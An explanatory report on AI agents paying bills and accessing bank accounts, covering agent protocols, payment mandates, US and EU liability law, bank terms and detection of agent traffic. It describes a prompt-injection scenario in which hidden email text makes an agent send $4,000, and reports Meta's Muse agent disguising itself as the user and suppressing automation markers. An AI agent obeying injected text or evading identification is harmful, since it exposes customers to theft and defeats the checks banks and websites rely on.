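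The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", is the newest and the most relevant to logging in. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, announced it on 6 October 2026. An agent finds a file on a company's website that lists the ways to connect. The agent can browse as a guest. If the task requires an account, the customer signs in through OAuth and chooses how much access to give the agent. The company decides whether the agent then uses its web pages, a programming interface or the company's own agent.

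*Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (poppy.md, 2026) lets the customer choose only between read-only and "write" access. As of 11 October, the published specification was a first draft, version 0.1, that left payments and finer permissions for later. That may be good enough for a shop. At a bank, "write" access without finer limits would give the agent much the same power as a shared password, although the bank would at least know which agent was acting. A bank could impose its own limits, but the draft gives it no standard way to tell the agent what they are.

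Banks have begun to use the card protocols, mostly in trials. *The Grammar of Agentic Commerce*, by Trusted Agents, reports that Santander completed live agent payments in controlled settings in March 2026, with Mastercard in Europe and with Visa in Latin America. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, launched a service in January that is meant to give card issuers KYA data alongside the card details, according to American Banker. Visa announced live agent transactions in July, according to Birch's *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026).

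Access to accounts is much further behind. None of the ten organisations named at Poppy's launch was a bank. The closest was Rocket, a mortgage lender. PYMNTS reports that in a live demonstration, Meta's Muse used Poppy to get a Rocket executive a preapproval letter within moments. Visa and Mastercard have since joined as design partners, which may help connect Poppy's logins to their payment systems. For now, a bank that wanted to admit agents to its accounts would have to assemble the parts itself.

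### Paying one electricity company

The customer with the $140 electricity bill could use such a system. Suppose that on 1 December 2026 she signs a mandate that lets her agent pay her electricity company up to $150 in each calendar month until 30 June 2027. The mandate contains the company's account number as well as its name. When the agent asks the bank to pay, the bank makes these checks:

1. The signature on the request is valid and recent, and the bank has not already processed the same request.
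2. The registry lists the key, and the company that runs the agent is still in good standing.
3. The access token belongs to this customer and to this agent.
4. The customer's signature on the mandate is valid, and she has not cancelled it.
5. The date is no later than 30 June 2027.
6. The payee's account number matches the one in the mandate.
7. The payment, added to what the agent has already paid that month, comes to no more than $150.
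8. The payment passes the checks the bank would make on any payment, such as whether she has enough money.

The December bill for $140 passes all eight. The bank pays it and sends her a receipt that names the agent. Over the seven months, the agent can pay at most 7 × $150 = $1,050, all of it to her electricity company. With a shared password, it could have sent everything in her account to anyone.

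In January the bill is $180. The request fails the seventh check, and the bank tells the agent why. The bank can also ask the customer directly whether to pay $180 to the electricity company this once. If she agrees, it makes the payment on her own approval and leaves the mandate unchanged. An agent might instead split the bill into payments of $150 and $30, so the bank has to add up the month's payments rather than check each one alone. The mandate would still allow the agent to pay the last $30 on 1 February, leaving $120 for that month's bill, whether or not the customer is happy with that.

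Next, suppose that a thief copies the access token from a badly protected log file. A basic OAuth token works for whoever holds it. Better systems bind the token to the agent's key, so that the bank accepts it only with a fresh signature from that key. The thief can't produce that signature, so the request fails. Resending one of the agent's old requests, signature included, fails the first check. If the thief has stolen the private key as well, the requests will look genuine until someone notices and suspends the key. Even then, the thief could only pay up to $150 a month towards the customer's electricity, which would do little harm.

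In March she changes her mind and cancels the mandate in her banking app. If the bank keeps the official record of mandates, the agent's next request fails at the fourth check, even if it arrives a second later. If another company keeps the record, the bank has to ask that company each time or accept some delay. A bank that refreshed its copy once an hour could honour a mandate for up to an hour after she cancelled it. Cancelling doesn't reverse earlier payments, so she would need to dispute those in the usual way.

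The forged bill that fooled her agent under the old arrangement would now fail the sixth check, since the fraudster's account number isn't in the mandate. The fraudster would have to deceive her when she signs it. If she copied the account number from a forged bill on 1 December, every later payment would pass all eight checks. Her signature shows that she approved the mandate's contents, but they may not be what she wanted.

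Limits were easy to write for this narrow example because the payee never changes and the bill is predictable. The same method would work for moving savings to her own named account. It would work less well for "find me a good holiday", where she can't name the payee in advance and a limit low enough to be safe may be too low to be useful. This is a reason to begin with bills and transfers between a customer's own accounts, and it fits Waller's remark about businesses with approved suppliers and budgets.

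### Why an agent might hide

All of this depends on the agent identifying itself. If a bank refuses every agent that does so, it keeps out the honest ones, while agents that pose as the customer may still get in. The customer then gains nothing from the agent's honesty.

Muse is the best-documented case. When Meta launched it on 8 September 2026, the company's engineers wrote that its browsing "will appear as your activity" to the websites it visits. Amazon blocked it on 20 September. According to Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Amazon complained that Meta had given no warning, that Muse "doesn't identify itself when it browses" and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the login details sit in secure storage on a virtual machine reserved for each user, and that Muse can use them without seeing them.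 Amazon published no evidence for its version, and nobody outside Meta appears to have checked Meta's description of how Muse handles login details.

Amazon's terms of service require agents to include identifying text in their web requests, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent from its marketplace*. But on paper, Amazon gives named agents less access than unnamed ones. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors, by name, which pages to stay away from. On 22 September, Search Engine Journal found that Amazon was using this file to ask 99 named programs, including GoogleAgent-Shopping, to stay off the entire site. Muse had no name for Amazon to list, and programs without their own entry fall under Amazon's general rule, which puts the cart, sign-in and account pages off limits but leaves the product pages open.

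The comparison is imperfect because many of the 99 are crawlers that collect pages for AI companies and have no customer behind them, and because robots.txt is only a request, which a program can ignore. Still, the file gives developers no reason to think that Amazon rewards agents for identifying themselves. Amazon also has commercial reasons to exclude shopping agents, much as banks have reasons to hold on to deposits. It sells its own shopping assistant, and it made more than $68 billion in 2025 from advertising that depends on people looking at its pages.

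US law puts little pressure on agents to identify themselves. In August 2026 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, threw out an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity, whose Comet browser shops for its users. The court held that under the federal anti-hacking law the shopper, not Perplexity, was visiting Amazon. The ruling may not protect Meta, because Muse runs on a machine that Meta provides, while Comet runs on the shopper's own computer. Amazon relied instead on its terms of service, which bind its customers, so it had to tell shoppers that they had broken the rules.

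Meta has not explained why Muse presented itself as the user. It may have been the easiest way to make an agent work on websites built for people. Loosemore suspects that avoiding liability was a large part of it. He tested Muse on a website he had built for looking up British rubbish collection dates. The site offers a connection designed for agents, but Muse used the ordinary web pages and did not say that it was an agent. One lookup proves little, but it is consistent with a finding from Fingerprint, a company that sells detection software. *How to Detect Meta's Muse AI Agent Traffic* says that Muse altered details of its browser and suppressed the usual markers of automation, while many other agents were signing their requests.

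Muse later began to sign at least some of its requests. HUMAN Security, which protects websites against bots, verified Muse's October traffic partly by checking digital signatures, according to Search Engine Journal's *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*. Between Amazon's block and that report, Meta also announced Poppy, and several large banks turned Muse away. The blocks may have led Meta to add the signatures, but Meta could have planned them from the start, and it has its own reasons to want a standard that lets Muse into more places.

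### Making it worthwhile to declare

A developer deciding whether its agent should declare itself can compare what the agent gets either way. Suppose that full access to customers' accounts is worth 100 to the developer, in whatever units it likes. An undeclared agent gets full access unless the bank catches it, which happens with probability *p*, so hiding is worth 100 × (1 − *p*). These numbers are invented, but they show how the bank's policy changes the choice:

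- If declared agents get nothing, hiding pays unless the bank catches every one of them.
- If declared agents get read-only access worth 20, hiding pays unless the bank catches more than 80 percent.
- If declared agents can also make limited payments, and this is worth 60, hiding pays only if the bank catches fewer than 40 percent.
- If getting caught also costs the developer 50, because of lost customers or a legal claim, that threshold falls to about 27 percent.

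A bank with poor detection has the most to gain from treating declared agents well. Large US banks offer read-only access, so they rely heavily on spotting agents that use passwords. Amazon identified Muse, but only 23 percent of merchants can clearly identify AI traffic, according to research that PYMNTS published. Banks are probably better at it than most merchants.

Agents seem to behave differently when businesses offer them better access. Muse uses an agreed connection where a business offers one and a browser elsewhere, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Personal AI Agents Like Meta Muse And OpenAI Dots Mean*. Meta tells businesses that such a connection should improve on the browser, for example by being more reliable or taking fewer steps. The Paypers' *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI agent over shopping access* reports that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, chose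 to support purchases through Muse at about the time Amazon blocked it. A customer whose agent has a reliable way to pay her electricity bill has little reason to give it her password too.

Robinhood, a US brokerage, already offers an official way for customers' AI agents to trade. Its accounts for agents hold separate money and have spending limits and a switch to turn the agent off, though the customer carries the risk, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

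Liability rules could add to the reward for disclosure. State of AI reports that in April 2026 American Express introduced protection for purchases made by agents, but only registered ones, which gives customers a reason to prefer an agent that registers. The six banks' principle that liability should reflect where the risk came in could also encourage disclosure, if a developer that hid its agent had to pay for the losses that followed. But liability can also discourage disclosure. If declaring an agent mainly makes its developer easier to sue, and hiding it leaves the bank or the customer to pay for the losses, developers will prefer to hide their agents, so the rule has to make hiding at least as expensive for them as declaring.

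Fullstory's *Agent Observability in the Age of Undercover AI Shoppers. Game On* predicts that every agent dealing with online retailers, banks, insurers or payment networks will identify itself by the end of 2027. Fullstory sells software that detects agents, so a different prediction would suit its business better. It also says that the agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already identify themselves, even though some websites turn them away. Large companies evidently have reasons to identify their agents that the arithmetic above leaves out, such as protecting their reputations and hoping to sign deals with the businesses that run those websites.

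The market is also concentrated. In October, Meta's and OpenAI's agents together made nearly 90 percent of the agent requests that HUMAN Security saw. Those were mostly visits to shops and travel sites, so the share at banks may differ. But if it is similar, agreements with a few companies would get most customers' agents to identify themselves, and reaching those agreements would be much easier than persuading thousands of developers.

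"Every agent" is still too strong. Some people run agents such as OpenClaw on their own computers, with no company to register them or take responsibility for them. The user could generate a key and sign the requests, but the registry would have nobody to check except the user. A thief who has a customer's password gains nothing by disclosing that software is using it, and no reward would change that, because the bank would never knowingly give the thief access.

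A bank that admits declared agents therefore still has to decide what to do with sessions that carry no signature. Loosemore argues that organisations should limit any action that matters, whoever seems to be in control. For a bank, this could mean requiring customers to confirm every new payee and unusually large transfer themselves. Customers who do their own banking would face this extra step too. Those with a declared agent could skip it for payments their mandates cover, which would be another reason to use a declared agent.

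## The case for letting customers choose their agents, and who bears the loss

Banks that block outside agents and banks that would admit registered ones agree that the bank should decide which agents to allow. Some agent developers, financial technology companies and consumer advocates think account holders should be free to appoint any helper they like, human or software. The bank could verify that the account holder made the appointment, but it could not veto the choice. Whoever chooses the helper, someone must bear the loss when it sends money to the wrong place, and US law has more rules on who that is than the banks' new terms suggest.

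### The arguments for customer choice

Perplexity has made the bluntest case for letting customers choose their agents. When Amazon told it in November 2025 to stop its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon, Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation*, that people have a right to hire an assistant and that software can be one. Plaid's chief operating officer, Eric Sager, made a narrower claim in a September 2025 joint announcement with JPMorganChase, saying that consumers should have the right to "access and share their own financial data". Consumer groups such as Consumer Reports backed a federal rule to that effect in 2024.

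The Blaze reports that David Sacks wants banks to support agents that customers direct. He points to American Express, whose customers can grant, limit and revoke access through Muse. But he calls read-only access a sensible interim step, and treats full access with the customer's password as a different category of risk. Support for customer-directed agents is therefore much broader for reading accounts than for moving money.

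The best argument for letting customers choose their agents is that banks already accept helpers they did not choose. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* lets a customer appoint a delegate, with a separate username and password, who can either just view her accounts or also make transactions. The customer is responsible for everything the delegate does, including transactions she "did not want or intend". Most states have also adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which normally gives a bank seven business days to accept a properly acknowledged power of attorney or ask for more proof. If the bank refuses without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept the power of attorney and pay the customer's legal costs.

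These laws require the helper to be a person, which can include a company but not a program. It makes sense to treat software differently, because a flaw in a popular agent could affect a million accounts on the same day, while a careless relative can empty only the account they help with. That is a reason to give the agent its own login and tight limits, as Wells Fargo does with delegates, but it doesn't show that the bank should choose the agent.

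A blind customer's screen reader may not work with the bank's website, and a customer with poor English may not understand a fee notice. Many such customers already give their password to a relative, who may be unavailable or dishonest. An agent could read the notice aloud at any hour and explain it in the customer's own language. But these customers are also among the least able to notice an agent's mistakes, so they gain most from a free choice of agent only if someone else bears much of the risk.

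Customer choice also matters for competition, because a bank has a conflict of interest in deciding whether a customer should use an agent that could earn her $320 a year by moving $10,000 elsewhere. Luca Cian, a professor at the University of Virginia, says that banks are shutting out other companies' agents while building their own, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*. If only the bank's own assistant can act for customers, no competing agent pushes the bank to be honest about where the best rate is.

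### Screen scraping and the right to share data

Banks and technology companies had this argument long before AI agents could pay bills. In *screen scraping*, a customer gives a budgeting app her bank username and password. The app's software logs in as her, downloads the pages and extracts the balances and transactions from the text. This needed no agreement with the bank, so a new app could work with almost any bank that had a website. But the app, or a data aggregator such as Plaid working for it, held a password it could use to do far more than read balances, and the connection could break whenever the bank redesigned a page.

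Aggregators have since moved many of these connections to interfaces that the banks provide. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October 2026 that the bank, when it can, blocks services that rely on shared credentials and screen scraping, according to Exame's *Bancos dos EUA restringem agentes de IA no acesso a contas* (2026). Some of these services presumably still get in.

Once the aggregators depended on the bank's interface, the dispute turned to its price. JPMorgan moved to charge them for access, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). JPMorgan's September 2025 agreement with Plaid includes a pricing structure, but the announcement gives no figures. A fee can be a fair charge for running the interface, but a high enough fee would shut out a small developer as effectively as a block.

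Customers have some control over these connections. In September 2026 Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, began rolling out a page where customers can see which apps are connected, choose which accounts each app can read and for how long, and disconnect it. Agent developers use these connections too. Perplexity's Personal CFO, for example, reads accounts through Plaid and cannot move money. But access still depends on the bank's willingness to provide it. Wells Fargo's *Connect Account Information Terms and Conditions* describe its data-sharing service as a free "convenience" that the bank may discontinue at any time.

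Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, was meant to make this convenience a right. It requires banks to give consumers information about their accounts on request, under rules written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). For this purpose the Act defines a consumer as an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Supporters of open banking think an app the customer has authorised is such a representative. Critics think Congress meant somebody with a trustee's duty of loyalty, which few app providers accept.

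The CFPB sided with the supporters in its October 2024 rule, which required banks to give data to "authorized third parties" through a developer interface, free of charge. Bank trade groups sued the same day, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped enforcement, so the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. Under new leadership, the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026. National Law Review reported in early November that the revised rule was still unpublished and that the open questions were whether banks may charge fees, who counts as a consumer's representative, and how to weigh choice against privacy and security.

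Even the 2024 rule would not have given a customer's agent the right to log in and pay her bills. It covered information, including the account details an app needs to set up a payment, but did not oblige the bank to take payment orders from an agent. US supporters of customer choice can therefore cite a disputed right to read accounts, but no general right to act in them.

The European Union has gone much further. Under its second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, a customer can use a licensed *payment initiation service*, a company that sends payment orders to her bank for her. The bank must accept these orders and may not require a contract with the company. It may refuse the company access only for objective reasons, backed by evidence, related to unauthorised or fraudulent use, and must report any refusal to its regulator. Britain kept much the same rules after leaving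 the EU.

Europe thus lets customers choose a company to act for them, but a regulator rather than the bank decides which companies qualify. The company needs a licence and must carry insurance or a similar guarantee. It must also identify itself to the bank rather than pose as the customer, which rules out the old kind of screen scraping. An agent that just logs in with the customer's password has no right of access under this system, so British banks could restrict such agents in November without rejecting open banking.

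European law also limits how independent an agent can be. The customer normally has to approve an online payment with two factors, and the approval must be tied to the amount and the payee. Exceptions include small payments and payments to payees she has marked as trusted, but an agent usually cannot send a large sum to anyone else without her approval. A licensed agent that prepares payments for her to approve would fit these rules well and give her most of the competition and some of the help that supporters of choice want.

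### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

No comparable US rule covers what happens when a customer permits an agent and the website refuses it. In the best-known case, which involves shopping, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet browser out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts while the case went on. The judge reasoned that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's.

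The Ninth Circuit threw out this order in August, treating the shopper as the visitor. But in 2016, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the same court held that Power broke the anti-hacking law by continuing to collect users' Facebook data after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the users had given permission. Power connected from its own computers, so an agent that logs in to a bank from its developer's remote machine looks more like Power than like Comet.

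The August ruling only partly helps the case for customer choice. It concerned a preliminary order, and it addressed whether Perplexity was hacking Amazon, not whether Amazon had to let Comet in. So far, a user's permission may protect the developer of an agent that runs on her own computer from a hacking claim, but it doesn't give the agent a right of access. A bank that lost the same argument about hacking could still block the agent by technical means, or close the account of a customer who broke its terms.

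### When a transfer is unauthorised

If an agent gets into an account and money is sent wrongly, US consumers can turn to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, which the CFPB applies through Regulation E. Under the Act, a transfer is *unauthorised* if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it.

One exception matters a great deal for agents. If the customer gave somebody her card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank to stop honouring them. The official commentary on Regulation E applies this to a family member or co-worker who takes more than the customer allowed, so she is fully liable for the excess.

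For a transfer that is unauthorised, the law caps what the customer can lose:

- She loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning that someone has lost or stolen her card or code.
- She loses at most $500 if she takes longer.
- If an unauthorised transfer appears on her statement and she doesn't report it within 60 days, she can lose everything a thief takes after that, as long as the bank could have prevented it had she spoken up.

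Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. In a lawsuit over her liability, the bank has to prove that the transfer was authorised. When she reports an error, the bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. The Act protects consumers, not businesses, and excludes most wire transfers.

Regulation E was not written with software in mind. It defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court could treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case she started the transfer herself. Or it could treat the company behind the agent as the person to whom she gave her password. The choice between these readings matters less than one might expect, as three cases show.

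In the first, the customer tells her agent to pay the $140 electricity bill, and it misreads the amount and pays $1,400. She almost certainly has no claim against the bank. If the agent is her tool, she made the payment. If its developer made the payment, the exception for people with access applies, because she gave the developer her password. She also benefits from the transfer, because the electricity company now owes her a refund or a credit of $1,260. If the agent had sent the $1,400 to a stranger by mistake, she would have got no benefit, but the exception would still leave her with the loss. She might recover it from the developer, depending on its terms and state law.

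In the second case, a fraudster deceives the agent into sending him $4,000. The law distinguishes two kinds of fraud on human customers. If a fraudster persuades a customer to send the money herself, she authorised the transfer, and Regulation E generally doesn't help her. If he tricks her into revealing her code and then uses it, the transfer is unauthorised, and Regulation E caps her loss.

An agent that pays a convincing forged bill is much like a human who pays one, so the customer would probably bear the loss. Prompt injection is harder to classify, and it is where the law has its largest gap. Suppose the customer asked her agent only to summarize her email, and hidden text in a message made it log in to her bank and send the $4,000. The bank would say that her agent made the transfer and that she had given it her password. She would reply that the fraudster made the transfer, that she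 never gave him access, and that he took control of her agent much as he might have tricked her out of a code. Her argument seems at least as good as the bank's, but neither the Act nor the commentary's examples settle the question.

The third case is clearer. A thief breaks into the systems of the agent's provider, copies the customer's password and steals $4,000. On a plain reading the transfer is unauthorised, because the thief had no authority to make it, the customer got nothing from it, and she gave her password only to the provider. If she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, she bears $50 and the bank returns $3,950. The bank might then try to recover that sum from the provider.

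The bank may consider this unfair, since it told her not to share the password and had no say in how the provider stored it. That is a reasonable objection about fairness between the bank and the provider, but the Act does not let the bank make the customer bear the loss for being careless.

### What the new terms say

The banks' agreements are much simpler and make the customer pay in all three cases. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon told customers who use outside agents to understand that "there's a liability transfer", as quoted by More in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*.

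JPMorgan Chase had started on that transfer well before the autumn. The 18 March version of its *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) has a section on AI agents. The bank relies on an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them herself, with "no obligation to investigate" their validity. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets her, does something unintended or exceeds its authority. If the bank asks, she must also provide proof that she withdrew the agent's permission in time.

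JPMorgan Chase's March text put the risk on customers who let agents use their credentials. An October revision prohibited third parties, including agents, from logging in with those credentials. More says the revision took effect on 27 October, while National Law Review gives 1 January 2027. The *Terms of use* for the bank's website also require any AI agent to identify itself at all times, label its traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether it is human.

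Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), tells customers that it may treat requests from an outside tool "as if they came directly from you" and may block some tools. According to National Law Review, the full section says that customers use agents at their own risk, treats all the agents' transactions as authorised and disclaims any duty to monitor them. Customers must also keep proof that they revoked an agent's permission. JPMorgan's March agreement already had the same requirement, although the trade newspaper American Banker thought Wells Fargo was apparently the first bank to tie liability to such proof, according to Realtid.

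In November Citi (2026) added Section H to its online agreement, which cautions customers against using outside agents and makes them responsible for what those agents do. More reports that Citi may treat an action as authorised even when somebody else took it using login details leaked from the AI service. PNC's agreement, effective in December, bars outside agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

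| Bank | May an outside agent act? | Who answers for its mistakes? | Unusual condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not with the customer's login details, since the October revision | The customer | She must be able to prove that she withdrew permission (March version) |
| Wells Fargo | Yes, at the customer's own risk, unless the bank blocks it | The customer | She must keep proof that she withdrew permission |
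| Citi | Citi advises against it and may end access without notice | The customer | She also answers for login details that leak from the agent's provider |
| PNC | Only if PNC specifically permits it | The customer | None reported |

Banks that block agents also have a use for these terms, because some agents will get past the block. But the terms also affect competition. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that customers take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. If Citi's assistant and an outside agent make the same mistake, the customer may therefore have to pay only for the outside agent's. Citi can justify some of that difference because it controls its own assistant and cannot inspect anybody else's. The difference still gives customers a reason to prefer Citi's assistant, regardless of which works better.

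### Why a contract cannot remove the protection

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, no agreement may waive a right the Act gives consumers. In 2021 guidance on a nearly identical situation, the CFPB said that a bank deciding whether a transfer was unauthorised could not rely on a term that removes a customer's protection because she shared her account information with a third party. The guidance does not bind courts, but it is based on the wording of the Act, which does.

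The new terms therefore change less than they appear to. They mostly repeat existing law when an agent misreads its user. If a thief uses a leaked password, a clause like Citi's conflicts with the law and should be unenforceable, at least for the transfers the Act covers. Citi's terms are subject to applicable law, as More notes, and JPMorgan limits its own liability only as far as the law allows.

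In the prompt injection case, a term saying that the agent's instructions count as the customer's can be evidence that helps the bank argue the agent had actual authority. But if a court found that the fraudster was the one who really started the transfer, the term would not protect the bank, because the customer's agreement about her agent does not authorise the fraudster.

Some of the procedural terms are also open to challenge. JPMorgan's agreement makes the bank's records of a customer's instructions binding unless they contain an obvious error, yet the Act puts the burden of proof on the bank. A bank can say that it won't investigate each instruction when it arrives, but it must still investigate after a customer reports an unauthorised transfer.

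The demand for proof of revocation is even odder. Under the Act, a customer's liability for an agent she gave access to her account ends when she tells the bank, not when she tells the agent. A Wells Fargo spokesperson told American Banker that customers can withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank cannot always see it. That is a fair reason to require notice to the bank, as the Act already does, but once she has given notice, the bank cannot make her protection depend on another document.

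This also answers a question from Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, in the same article: what happens if the customer can show that she told the agent to stop, but it carries on anyway? If she told only the agent, she probably still bears the loss, but if she also told the bank, later transfers are unauthorised. She should tell both, and then change her password.

The same terms have much more force in a business's agreement, which the Act doesn't cover, than in a household's. If a small company's agent wires $40,000 to a fraudster, the company has no $50 cap on its loss, and its rights depend mainly on commercial law, its contract and whether the bank followed a reasonable security procedure.

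A term that would fail in court can still discourage claims if customers believe it. Someone who has read that she is responsible for everything her agent does may never report a theft. The courts may also take a long time to correct that belief. Hill (2026) reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation, but JPMorgan's agreement sends disputes about its digital services to individual arbitration if either side asks. Small claims are an exception, and customers can opt out within 60 days of accepting the agreement. An arbitrator's decision doesn't bind other banks or customers.

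### Who should bear the loss

Federal officials have not settled who bears the loss. Treasury nominee Rebekah Jurata declined to say who should pay for a rogue agent's transfer, citing "a lot of unanswered questions". She said she wanted consumers to be able to use the new tools to improve their returns, and promised to work with bank regulators within the existing legal framework, FedScoop reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been firmer in September. He told a House committee that AI companies should be "liable for what they build and generate", and opposed exempting them. But he was talking about AI in general, and neither he nor Jurata proposed a rule for bank accounts.

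The CFPB could do more than either of them by adding a few sentences to its commentary on Regulation E. An example there in which hidden text hijacks a customer's agent would resolve the hardest of the three cases without a new law. The bureau's review of Section 1033 is about access to data and will not settle who pays for a bad transfer.

Who bears the loss may affect how carefully customers choose their agents. Suppose a customer's agent earns her an extra $320 a year on $10,000 but loses the entire balance if it fails. If she bears every loss, she comes out behind on average once the chance of failure exceeds 3.2 percent a year ($320 ÷ $10,000). She therefore has a strong reason to choose a careful agent, though she can't easily tell which agents are careful. If her loss is capped at $50, she comes out ahead even if the agent fails every year, and the bank pays the other $9,950 each time.

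The case for customer choice is weakest on who bears the loss. If customers may choose any agent, and banks must accept every agent and refund every loss, neither customers nor developers have much reason to be careful. Supporters of choice can't reasonably ask for all three. The banks' new terms avoid this problem by making customers bear all the losses, but they also leave developers with little to lose, even though the developer is usually the only party that can make an agent harder to deceive.

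The European rules for payment initiation services divide losses better. If a payment is unauthorised, the bank must refund the customer by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects her of fraud. If the payment service was at fault, it must then compensate the bank, and its compulsory insurance makes it more likely to be able to pay. The insurer also has a reason to ask how good the service's software is before covering the company.

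A US version would need a way to identify which company's agent made the payment, which is impossible if the agent posed as the customer. A developer that wants customers to be free to choose its agent would have to let the bank see that they had chosen it.

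## Whether a bank can tell software from a person

A bank has to detect agents before it can block them, limit them or make their developers pay for losses. If an agent doesn't identify itself, the bank has to infer from the session that software is in control. Several research groups have done this almost perfectly on test websites. It is harder for banks, because nearly all their sessions are probably human, some agents imitate people, and a customer and her agent can take turns within one session.

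### What reaches the bank during a session

A bank always receives the network address of any machine that connects to it, and can look up whether the address belongs to a home broadband provider, a mobile network or a data centre. Few people do their banking from a data centre, although someone using an employer's network or a privacy service may appear to. *Detecting AI agent use & abuse* (McGinley-Stempel, 2025) found that OpenAI's early agent Operator connected from known Microsoft data-centre addresses, which made it easy to spot. An agent running on the user's own computer had the user's address, so the address could not show whether the user or the agent was controlling the browser.

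The browser also reveals details about itself. Before any page loads, it sends the bank's server a list of the encryption methods it supports, which varies between programs. Each request carries headers, short lines of text that describe the browser. Once the page loads, a script can read the screen size, time zone, installed fonts and number of processor cores. Together these details form a *fingerprint*, and unusual values can expose an agent. For example, *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT's agent always reported 13 processor cores and a single font, whether it identified itself as a Linux machine or a Mac.

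Many agents control the browser through tools such as Playwright, which programmers also use to test websites. These tools can leave traces, such as a browser setting that indicates automatic control. An agent that runs as a browser extension may load recognisable files into the page, as *A Whole New World* (2025) notes. Such traces are good evidence of software, but software can hide them, so their absence is only weak evidence of a person.

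Wang and colleagues compared the behavioural biometrics (patterns of typing, pointing, touching and timing) of seven agents with those of 56 students. The students' pointers moved continuously across the page, while every agent's pointer jumped to whatever it clicked. Three agents typed with average gaps of about 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys, much faster than the students, and most of the others pasted text or filled in the field directly. The students' typing also varied more from one keystroke to the next, and they often pressed a key before releasing the last one.

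The bank can also see the order in which a visitor opens pages and how long each step takes. Some agents in the same study scrolled instantly to the part of the page they needed, probably because they could read the page's underlying code, while others worked their way down in short jumps. BioCatch, which sells behavioural detection to banks, argues that navigation also gives clues to an agent's purpose, because an agent probing a bank's defences tries one thing after another. An agent with a legitimate task might do the same if it can't find the right button.

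Another possible clue is whether the visitor leaves the page. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends that survey researchers record when participants switch windows, since they may be consulting an AI model. This clue would be less useful to a bank, because people often leave a payment page to look at an invoice.

Instead of these signals, a telephone call gives the bank the sound of a voice, the timing of the replies and a phone number, which callers can fake. Software can compare the voice with a recording of the customer or look for signs of artificial speech, but ordinary phone lines remove some useful detail. A good copy of the customer's voice may pass the comparison. An artificial voice doesn't prove fraud, since some people who cannot speak use a device that speaks for them. The studies of web agents measured typing,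 pointing and network traffic, so their accuracy figures don't apply to calls.

### Why it matters where the agent runs

An agent can run on a remote server, work inside the customer's browser, control her whole computer or use an official interface. These routes leave the bank with different evidence:

| Where the agent works | Network address | Browser and device | Typing and pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
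| On a remote server | Usually a data centre's | The provider's | Mostly the agent's |
| Inside the customer's browser | The customer's | The customer's | A mixture of the agent's and the customer's |
| Across the customer's whole computer | The customer's | The customer's | Mostly the agent's |
| Through an official interface | The provider's | None | None |

Only software uses the official interface, so the bank doesn't need to detect an agent there. It can go straight to determining whose agent it is and what the agent may do.

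Of the other kinds of agent, a remote one is usually the easiest to detect, because it logs in from a data centre instead of the customer's own laptop or phone. However, a thief with the customer's password could also log in from a data centre.

An agent running in the customer's own browser is the hardest kind to tell apart from her. It uses her IP address, her device and often a session she has already logged in to, so checking for her usual device doesn't help. The bank has to rely on how the agent types, points and moves through the pages, and the customer may be doing some of that herself. If she logs in, lets the agent fill in a payment form, then corrects the amount and submits the payment, neither "human" nor "agent" accurately describes the whole session.

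Oscilar, which sells fraud detection to financial firms, found such handoffs in about 1 in 9 of the interactive agent sessions it classified, according to Help Net Security's *Oscilar Agentic Intelligence brings AI agent detection to real-time risk decisions*. For one leading agent that works inside the browser, the figure was 1 in 4.

An agent that controls the whole computer is also hard to tell from the customer. It uses the customer's own device and internet address, and it may leave fewer traces of browser automation. But it usually takes over the pointer and keyboard while it works, which gives the bank a longer unbroken stretch of behaviour to judge. That may still not be enough to identify the agent. According to American Banker, Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, said he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted that his own bank's systems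 could tell their activity from his.

### What the detection companies have counted

Oscilar identified 198,538 agent sessions between 1 September and 22 October 2026 on financial services, payment and business software platforms. Of these, 13 percent reached a payment page and 7 percent reached an account application. Fifteen percent carried no identifying header or signature, and Oscilar detected them from device and network signals alone.

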